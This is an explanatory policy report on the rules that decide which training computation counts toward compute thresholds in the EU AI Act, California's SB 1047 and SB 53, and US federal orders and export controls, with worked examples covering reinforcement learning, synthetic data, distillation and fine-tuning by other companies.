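# Counting Rules for Training Compute in AI Statutes and Guidance

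## What training compute is and what a counting rule decides

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. Since 2023, governments have set compute thresholds, and a developer whose model took more operations than the threshold owes extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or assessing risks. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, has one at 10^26. Producing a modern model involves many separate pieces of work, some of them done by other models, so applying a threshold requires deciding which pieces to count. The counting rule is the part of a law or its guidance that specifies which pieces belong in the total.

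An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. It is usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store most fractional numbers. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, it would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26.

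Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but they count training operations because the count is much easier to get. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, across more than six orders of magnitude, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can't test ability until there is a model. A cloud provider can check the compute used without seeing the model. Using less compute usually makes a model less capable, which discourages evasion, and compute tracks spending, so small firms fall below the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also mention that compute combines the size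 of the model and the amount of data in one number. Everyone in this literature treats compute as a rough proxy at best. Compute predicts error, error predicts ability and ability predicts risk, each only loosely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, expects any fixed threshold to catch more and more models. Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 work and later co-founded Anthropic, said in December 2026 that compute tracks the advance of the best models less closely than outsiders had expected, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

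### The work that goes into a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict the next piece of text from the input text. These pieces, called tokens, are mostly short words and parts of words. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts with weights that hold no knowledge and runs trillions of tokens of text, code and other data through the model. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to users' questions. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics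 model. Partly because fine-tuning takes so little compute, they advised regulators to count pretraining alone.

Reinforcement learning has grown fast and now makes up a larger share of training compute, which a counting rule limited to pretraining leaves out. In this stage the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, and describes a shift since then towards large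 amounts of reinforcement learning on pretrained models.

A developer can save a model's weights at any point in training. This saved copy is called a checkpoint, and the developer can train more than one model from it. For example, a checkpoint from the end of pretraining might become a chat model in March and a coding model in June. A counting rule has to specify whether the coding model's total includes the pretraining compute or only the compute from the few weeks of training specific to that model.

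Some of the training data may come from a model. Developers use such synthetic data to get more worked examples, or cleaner ones, than people have written, and producing it can take as much compute as the training it is used for. *RODS* (2026), a paper on training a small model to use software tools, gives an unusually clear account of this compute. Training the small model took eight chips 56 hours, or 448 chip-hours. Another 448 chip-hours went to running a model eight times the size, which wrote practice problems for the small one. Each basic problem needed between nine and fifteen calls to the larger model even when nothing went wrong, because the system planned the problem, wrote it, checked each turn, smoothed the wording and graded the result. Most of those calls produced no text for the small model to learn from, so a counting rule needs to specify whether they are part of its training.

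Distillation raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. One model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may train on text the teacher generated, in which case distillation and synthetic data are the same thing. Or it may generate its own text and have the teacher score every token. Either way, the student needs little compute to learn what took the teacher a great deal. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call the omission of the teacher's training the "distillation loophole". Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it.

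Such gaps can appear even when nobody is hiding anything. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) compares ways of distilling a model and reports 16.42 chip-hours of student training for the method that prepares the teacher beforehand, against 36.88 for a rival method. The paper states that the 16.42 figure excludes preparing the teacher. That is sensible for a researcher who wants to know how fast students learn, but a regulator's count based on this figure would omit the step that distinguishes the method.

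### How developers estimate the number

Developers estimate training compute in one of two ways rather than counting each operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* traces both methods to an earlier OpenAI article, *AI and Compute*.

One estimate works from the design of the model. When a token passes through, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Generating text requires only this forward pass:

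generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. For every layer of the model the computer has to find how the error depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can hand the calculation back to the layer before. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, and the sum is six:

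training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues set out this arithmetic in 2020, and the European Commission cites them for the second formula. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) still uses both figures and adds them together for reinforcement learning. A token that the model generates and then trains on once takes eight operations per parameter, two for generation and six for training. In practice, developers discard many attempts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the generation of every attempt, so a problem that takes the model twenty tries to solve requires twenty times the generation compute of a single attempt before any training happens.

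Many current models use only part of their weights to process each token, and the number of operations depends on these active parameters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore uses active parameters in the formula for generation. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active, so using the full parameter count would inflate its compute total about 23 times. The Commission's guidelines define "parameters" as the total number of parameters, but offer the formula only for some "dense" models, meaning those that use all their weights on every token.

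The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues ignored this work because it is small when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model) is well above a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. Most of their training runs used passages of 1,024 tokens. By their expression, a model with a width of 12,000 that processes a text of 144,000 tokens does as much of the omitted work as of the counted work, though newer designs reduce the omitted work. The Commission's guidelines misstate the condition by comparing a twelfth of the text's length with the number of parameters instead of the width, and any language model meets that condition. The error is harmless for ordinary pretraining but could matter for reinforcement learning, where attempts are long.

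The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure, and utilisation is the share of it that the chips achieve, which is always below 100 percent because they wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. The Commission's worked examples put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second, so 20,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation would take about 88 days to perform 6 × 10^25 operations. Peak speed also depends on the number format, since chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, but the EU's guidance counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

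Utilisation is the least reliable input to the Commission's hardware formula. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) at Thomson Reuters, the information company, took an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, trained it further, and applied the formula to each stage. They arrived at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, compared with 7.1 × 10^23 for the same chip time at full utilisation. Reinforcement learning, including the chips that ran the scoring models, made up 44 percent of their total and was the part they knew least well. They measured its utilisation on a smaller model and applied the results to their own, using 35 percent, plus or minus 16.5 points, for one stage and 56 percent, plus or minus 19.3 points, for the next. For continued pretraining they used 85 percent, which is far above Epoch AI's typical range, perhaps because they measured how busy the chips were,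 which gives a higher figure than measuring how much arithmetic the chips completed. The Commission asks for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" but does not specify how to measure it. In a separate study of spending, Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and only 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of generating text and keeps chips waiting more.

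The Thomson total also excludes the compute used to pretrain the model the team started from, which Alibaba had trained and given away.

### One model, five totals

In an invented example, a developer pretrains a student model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and by six gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations.

The developer then applies reinforcement learning, which adds 3.5 × 10^25. Of this, 2.5 × 10^25 is used to generate attempts and 1.0 × 10^25 to update the weights. Working back from these figures with the formulas, the student generates about 62 trillion tokens and trains on about 8 trillion, so most of the tokens it generates are never used to update the weights.

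Part of the pretraining data is synthetic. A teacher model with 500 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens, which took 2 × 500 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.0 × 10^25, operations. The developer kept the best tenth. Those 1 trillion tokens are among the 50 trillion used in pretraining, so the 6.0 × 10^25 operations already include training the student on them. The operations still to be counted are those the teacher used to generate the tokens, 1.0 × 10^24 for the ones the developer kept and 9.0 × 10^24 for the rest. Training the teacher had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to pretraining a model of its size on 40 trillion tokens.

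| What the total includes | Operations added | Running total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the student | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | No |
| and its reinforcement learning | 3.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| and the synthetic data it trained on | 0.1 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| and the synthetic data thrown away | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| and the training of the teacher | 12.0 × 10^25 | 2.25 × 10^26 | Yes |

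The weights are the same in every row, but whether the student passes 10^26 depends on the rule. In this order, the total passes 10^26 only when the rule counts the compute for nine trillion tokens that the student never saw. Pretraining alone would put the student over a threshold of 10^25, whichever of these rules applied. The table omits fine-tuning because another 10 billion tokens of it would add 1.2 × 10^22, too little to change the totals shown.

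Other rules could also give totals that are not in the rows. A rule that counted only the operations that directly change the student's weights would include pretraining and the updating part of reinforcement learning, for a total of 7.0 × 10^25. A rule that counted each run separately, and treated reinforcement learning from a checkpoint as a separate run, would give 6.0 × 10^25 for one run and 3.5 × 10^25 for the other.

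Measurement can also change the result. The third and fourth rows differ by about 9 percent, well within the 30 percent error that the EU's guidance permits. If the developer logged its chip time and assumed 40 percent utilisation throughout, but the chips ran at only 20 percent during reinforcement learning, it would record 7.0 × 10^25 for that stage instead of 3.5 × 10^25. The student's total would then exceed 10^26 even without counting the teacher's compute.

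Counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning is better than counting only pretraining, the first row, as Heim and Koessler would have done. They argued that the scaling laws that justify the proxy describe pretraining, that later stages are small, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring again each time would be a burden. Later stages are not small for a model like this one, whose reinforcement learning adds 58 percent to its pretraining compute. Their point about scaling laws is harder to dismiss, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may not add the same ability as one spent on pretraining, and adding the two treats them as equal. But leaving out reinforcement learning assumes that it adds no ability, which is plainly worse, since Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times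 as much training compute.

Casper and colleagues favour the count in the last row. They want a rule to include all the compute the developer uses to produce the final system, including compute for discarded work and for training teachers, because developers would have a reason to shift work into any category the rule left out. They make two main exceptions. The first is work that only reduces risks to society, since counting it would penalise developers for caution. The second is the compute behind resources that are free for anyone to use, so if the teacher were freely available, the student's count would fall back to 1.05 × 10^26 or below. They recognise that a developer could exploit this second exception by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it as a free resource, and suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released within, say,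 the previous six months.

That last repair depends on who made the resource and when, and no formula for counting operations includes either fact. Casper and colleagues borrow two practices from financial accounting, itemised reports that an auditor can check and reasoned estimates where exact figures are missing. These help a developer document a total once everyone agrees what belongs in it. Deciding what belongs is an older problem, which banks faced before 2008. A bank would set up a legally separate entity, called a conduit, which borrowed money for short periods to buy long-term assets such as mortgages. The capital that regulators required of the bank depended on its assets, much as a developer's duties depend on its computing operations. Whether the conduit's assets were included depended largely on consolidation, the accounting step that puts another entity's assets and debts on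 a company's own balance sheet. The bank had created the conduit and often stood ready to support it, but the conduit legally owned the mortgages. The bank's accountant therefore had to decide which of the conduit's assets to treat as the bank's own, and more careful measurement could not settle that.

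## California: the original run plus the developer's later changes

California's two main bills on large AI models, both by Senator Scott Wiener, use the same threshold of 10^26 operations but treat later training differently. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish information about risks, has been in force since January 2026.

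### SB 1047: a separate limit for fine-tuning

The final text of *California Senate Bill SB1047* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computation would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers were to make reasonable estimates of these costs themselves. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both operation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

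The $100 million limit would have raised the effective threshold for a new model from the start. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the June 2024 draft, cites a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, about 40 percent more than the bill's stated threshold, and the effective threshold would have kept rising as computing got cheaper. For fine-tuning, the operation count was the stricter limit, because 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million.

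A "covered model derivative" was a copy with less fine-tuning than this, an unmodified copy, a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning, or a copy combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm, even if another company had done the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned past the limit became the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. The final wording seems to contain a mistake, because the condition that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million also appears in the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 was not a derivative, so the original developer had no duties for it. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since the original developer did have duties for unmodified copies.

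The fine-tuning limit changed several times before the bill reached this text. Until June 2024 there was none. Any modified copy was a derivative, so a company that released a model's weights might have had to answer for a model somebody else had trained much further. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June ended derivative status once the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. It also required the first company to give later developers enough information to apply the test, or as Mowshowitz put it, "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can divide by four". The draft did not clearly pass responsibility to the second company, although Mowshowitz read it that way. It released the first company, but the second had duties only if its own model was covered, and no provision settled whether the first company's operations counted towards that.

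Two weeks later, amendments described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. Any covered model fine-tuned with that much compute would count as a separate covered model. The two limits are the same for an original model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For one of 10^27, the fixed limit is only 3 percent of the original compute, so the second company becomes responsible after much less fine-tuning. The fixed limit is also easier to apply, since the second company only has to know whether the original was covered.

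The $10 million condition came in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. A company would have duties only if it did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning itself, because an open model may already have had an unknown amount before its release. Five unconnected companies could then each add 2 × 10^25 operations in turn without any becoming a developer, although the last model would contain 10^26 operations of added training. Calvin expected the common law to stop companies from deliberately splitting a run.

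SB 1047 did not specify which operations counted toward the first total of 10^26. The bill covered a model "trained using" that much compute, so a developer could have argued about whether its own reinforcement learning was included. In his veto message, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom objected to relying on size and cost at all, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention the question of which operations to count.

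### SB 53: one test for the model and another for the company

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the one based on the cost of computing. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks, so a very large model built for a single purpose would fall outside the law.

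The next sentence sets the counting rule, which adds the compute of the first training run to that of all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a developer trains a chat model and a coding model from the same checkpoint, the full pretraining compute therefore counts towards each. The chat model's fine-tuning presumably does not count towards the coding model, because the developer did not apply it to the weights from which the coding model came.

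Commentators agree that the total is cumulative. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as compute from initial training and later modification. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) paraphrases the sentence as covering later modifications "applied to the model", which leaves out the words "the developer". Those words make the count less certain when several companies have worked on a model in turn. SB 53 defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "developer", so it is unclear whether the second company must count the first company's fine-tuning.

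Whether a company has duties depends on the separate definition of a frontier developer. This is a person (which in law can be a company) who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and for that model "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the 10^26 specification. On the most natural reading, the company must use that much itself. One could argue otherwise, because the specification includes the counting sentence, which covers the original run, whoever carried it out. But then the compute condition would have almost no effect, since any company that trained a frontier model further would meet it automatically. The rest of the act also supports the narrower reading. Its findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it provides for a yearly review to keep the definition to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The committee's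 analysis also treats the condition as separate, though it loosely describes it as having "access to" the compute.

Curl (2025) reaches a different result in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. He argues that the text seems to count the base model's pretraining. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, might then technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. His reading follows from the definition of a frontier model, but he does not discuss the wording about how much computing power the person has used. Under that wording, Airbnb is not a frontier developer unless it runs more than 10^26 operations of its own.

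The table shows how both bills apply to a company B that trains company A's open model further and releases the result. It omits SB 1047's dollar thresholds and uses the narrower reading of SB 53.

| A's model | B adds | SB 1047: who has duties for B's version | SB 53: who has duties for B's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | A, since it is a derivative | Nobody |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | B | Nobody |
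| 9 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Unclear | Nobody |
| 9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | B | B |

In the first row, A still has to publish a report on its own model under SB 53, but A doesn't deploy B's version. The bills differ most clearly in the second row, where SB 53 in effect raised the limit for a company that builds on another's frontier model from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^26. In the third row, the finished model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and is a frontier model, yet neither company is a frontier developer. SB 1047 is unclear in this case because its fine-tuning limit applied only if the original was already a covered model.

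The result changes if B is already a frontier developer because of another model. A frontier developer must publish a report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and the act does not require the developer to have trained the original. Two companies could therefore do identical work on the same open model, and only the one with a frontier model of its own would have to report.

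Curl also considered the opposite risk. If the base model's compute does not count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build products on language models, could fine-tune strong open models and deploy something close to the frontier with little oversight. SB 53 allows this under the narrower reading of its developer definition. Curl's compromise is to count cumulative compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb, but it would require a definition of "substantial".

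A corporate group might also divide the work between subsidiaries. One could pretrain a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another could add 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together when it identifies large developers, who owe further duties, but has no such rule for compute. SB 1047 defined a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and SB 53's definitions have no equivalent. A court might well disregard such an arrangement, but it could not rely on SB 53's definitions to do so.

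### Operations that SB 53 does not mention

The counting sentence covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which is broad enough to include generating and scoring attempts as well as updating the weights. It is less clear whether the computation used to generate synthetic data counts. A developer could argue that generating text with a teacher model is neither a training run nor a modification of an earlier model. A regulator could reply that this was computing "for" the original run, and that a list introduced by "include" need not be complete. The same reply would cover the computation used to generate text that the developer threw away, and perhaps the computation used to filter web pages. The invented student model in the previous section took 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and 1.05 × 10^26 with all the synthetic data, so its status depends on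 whether the synthetic data counts. It is also unclear whether failed training runs count, though "the original training run" seems to mean the one that produced the model.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute to close the distillation loophole. A developer that trained the teacher itself with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer, and if it is also a large one, it must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But it doesn't have to publish a report on the student, the model that customers use. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may have no duties at all. New York's law borrows much of California's wording but deals with distillation separately.

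The act's drafters may not have considered merged models. A developer can average the weights of two models with almost no computation. If each model took 7 × 10^25 operations to train, the act does not specify whether the merged model's total is 7 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^26, because it refers only to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular.

The act partly settles how to treat different number formats. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, and nothing in its text discounts operations on numbers stored in fewer bits. But it specifies no estimation method or margin of error, so a developer that estimates compute from chip time can choose what utilisation to assume.

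A developer need not report its total to anyone. Every frontier developer must publish a report that includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A company that decides it is below the threshold files nothing. A company that releases open weights does not have to give the figure to those who build on them, though the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have required it. Curl mentions that Alibaba has not disclosed the compute behind Qwen, so neither a company that fine-tunes the model nor a regulator can be sure of its total. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

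### Guidance so far, and the case for a short formula

State bodies have done little to fill these gaps. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis summarises the 10^26 definition but omits the counting sentence. It records that late amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which invited comments until June 2026, repeats the statutory text without explaining how to count. Newsom's administration recommended stronger oversight in November 2026. The proposals listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include independent testing and emergency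 shutdowns but no change to the counting rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

AB 1, a bill Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would rewrite SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. The law could then cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which SB 53 leaves out. If the definition of a frontier developer otherwise stayed the same, the law would also cover a company that added more than 10^25 operations to an open model, a stricter limit than the one in SB 1047.

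The best argument for a short formula is the history of SB 1047. Its drafters rewrote the fine-tuning rule repeatedly in one summer and still ended up with a definition of derivatives that fails when read literally. SB 53 deals with pretraining and later training in one sentence, and its phrase "other material modifications" can cover techniques invented after the Legislature voted. A short formula also suits the act's aims for the Department's review, which call for a simple test that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. An outsider who knows a model's size and training data can estimate the compute used in the original run, but cannot estimate how much synthetic text the developer discarded. Since the main duties are to publish and report, a wrong answer about coverage in a close case does limited harm.

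However, the formula is least clear in the close cases where a counting rule matters, and the company that would bear the duties first decides in private whether they apply. Curl warns that leaving such terms to enforcement could mean years of litigation and conflicting rulings. Under SB 53, disputes may not even get that far, because it is hard to challenge a total that nobody outside the company sees. Requiring developers near the threshold to file an estimate and note what they included would help more than a longer list of operations, which would not solve this problem. The Office of Emergency Services already receives confidential risk summaries from large developers and could take these estimates without any change to the formula.

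## US federal rules and bills: from the 2023 order to 2026

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models, including how they tested them and protected the weights. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* quotes the order as covering any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models had to be reported.

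### What the order left open

SB 53 later used nearly the same phrase but added a sentence on what to count, which the order lacked. "Trained using" could fit any total for the hypothetical student model in the first section, from 6.0 × 10^25 for pretraining alone to 2.25 × 10^26 with the teacher's training included, because the developer used the teacher to train the student. The phrase also does not specify whose training counts, so a company that fine-tuned another developer's model for a week could not tell whether the earlier months of pretraining counted towards its own total.

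For biological models, counting earlier training could even have removed a duty. Suppose a company takes a general model pretrained on text with 5 × 10^25 operations and trains it on protein sequences with another 2 × 10^23. If only the second stage counts, the model is a biological one and exceeds the 10^23 threshold. If both stages count, protein sequences account for only 0.4 percent of the training compute, so the model is not "primarily" biological, and its total is below the 10^26 threshold.

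In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a draft reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The rule would have required developers to report quarterly, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The draft relied mainly on the executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the agency had made the rule final, so none of the rule's definitions became binding on developers.

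### Control 4E091: a detailed count for exports

A week before the revocation, the same agency issued a rule with a much fuller count of training compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restricted exports of advanced chips and added a new control, numbered 4E091, on model weights. The control covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, unless the exporting company was based in the United States or one of 18 partner countries and met security conditions. For most other destinations, officials would have presumed that a licence should be refused. A counting error could therefore have led to an illegal export, whereas under SB 53 it usually leads to a missing report.

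The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if any appeared.

A technical note defines "operations". The count must cover all steps of the training process, including pretraining and "any subsequent training", such as fine-tuning, but not "the collection and curation of the input training data". It should therefore include generating and scoring attempts in reinforcement learning, which can't run without them, though the note doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The note's one worked example, a model with a single layer, gives the usual six operations per parameter for each piece of training data.

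The count applies "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". A developer would apparently have to base the count on the model's design instead of on how long its chips ran, and could leave out calculations that its software repeats only to save memory.

### Synthetic data under the export rule

A further note limits how far the exclusion for data collection and curation covers synthetic data, such as practice problems written by a teacher model. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations go to training on unpublished data from a single other model, the operations used to generate that data count. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the operations used to train it count too. Up to 10 percent, the rule in effect treats generating the data as curation and doesn't count it.

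The hypothetical student model shows how much depends on that figure. Training the student took 9.5 × 10^25 operations, not counting the teacher's work, and 1.2 × 10^24 of those went to training on the one trillion tokens kept from the teacher's ten trillion. The table compares this with a developer that keeps all ten trillion and drops nine trillion tokens of other text to make room. For now, the table excludes text the student generates during reinforcement learning.

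| Synthetic data the student trains on | Share of its operations | What the rule adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens, closed teacher | 1.3% | Nothing | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| 10 trillion tokens, closed teacher | 12.6% | Generating the data and training the teacher | 2.25 × 10^26 |
| 10 trillion tokens, open teacher | 12.6% | Generating the data | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 10 trillion tokens, in a published data set | 12.6% | Nothing | 9.5 × 10^25 |

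The developer in the second row does no more computing than the one in the first, but its counted total is more than twice as high. A developer near the threshold would have had good reason to limit synthetic data to 9.9 percent, or to publish the data set and keep the models closed.

Splitting the work between several teacher models would not have helped much. Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of one model count as a single generating model. If several closed models together supply the data for more than 10 percent of the operations, the student's total includes the training compute of whichever took the most compute to train. The note forbids counting any training operation twice, so if one model taught two teachers, its training compute is counted once in the student's total.

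Reinforcement learning fits these provisions badly. The student's attempts are also unpublished data from a closed model, and training on them takes 1.0 × 10^25 operations, or 10.5 percent of the student's total. These attempts alone don't change the count, because the total already includes the student's training and the generation of its attempts. But the student and the teacher are two closed models that together supply the data for 11.8 percent of the operations. Read literally, the provision on several models therefore adds the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 operations even in the first row, where the teacher supplied very little data. The drafters were probably thinking of pretraining data.

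A more serious weakness is that the 10 percent test measures how much the student trains on the teacher's output, while distillation is useful because the student learns a lot from little training. Fine-tuning the student on ten billion tokens from a much stronger closed model would take about 0.01 percent of the student's operations, so the developer would add nothing for the teacher. The note therefore closes only part of the distillation loophole that Casper and colleagues describe. It also requires a figure that the student's developer may not have, because the teacher can belong to another company, which has no duty to disclose how much compute it used.

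### Closed models built on open ones

Control 4E091 exempted published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It also wanted companies to be free to fine-tune open models, so it exempted closed models built on them, up to a limit on the additional training. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. Even above that limit, the control applied only if the finished model reached 10^26 operations in total.

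The rule does not specify the base for the 25 percent. The entry for 4E091 has two notes numbered 2. One defines operations, and the other exempts closed models that are weaker than the best open one. The word "defined" suggests that the rule refers to the definition, but the definition covers both pretraining and later training, so the base could be the operations used to train the original open model or the finished one. Twenty-five percent of the finished model's operations equals a third of the original's, which is also the fraction the EU uses for modified models.

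The percentage is better read as referring to the original model. Any finished model that the control covers was trained with at least 10^26 operations, so 25 percent of its total is at least 2.5 × 10^25. If the percentage referred to the finished model, the fixed figure would never be the higher of the two and would have no purpose. When the percentage refers to the original model, the fixed figure applies to open models trained with less than 10^26 operations and the percentage applies to larger ones.

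The table shows how both readings apply when company B trains company A's open model further and keeps the result closed. In this example, no stronger open model exists.

| A's open model | B adds | If 25% refers to A's model | If 25% refers to the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | Controlled (limit 5 × 10^25) | Exempt (limit 6.5 × 10^25) |
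| 9 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Controlled (limit 2.5 × 10^25) | Controlled (limit 3.75 × 10^25) |
| 8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Exempt (limit 2.5 × 10^25) | Exempt (limit 2.55 × 10^25) |
| 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Not covered (total below 10^26) | Not covered (total below 10^26) |

The first three cases also appeared in the comparison of California's bills. In the third, neither company has duties under SB 53. The export rule doesn't have this gap because it applies to the weights. Whoever sends them abroad needs the licence, no matter how many companies trained the model.

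The rule contains a mistake that affects the fourth case. The rule's introduction gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the text of the control gives 2.5 × 10^25. If the 25 percent refers to A's model, B's model would be controlled under the lower figure. The higher figure is the legal one because the control is the part that amends the regulations.

A developer could also have used the exemption on its own work. For example, it could have published a checkpoint trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, added 2.4 × 10^25 in private, and exported the closed result freely, although the total would have been 1.14 × 10^26. Casper and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their own exception for free resources. In this exemption, the limit on added training at least keeps the weakness small.

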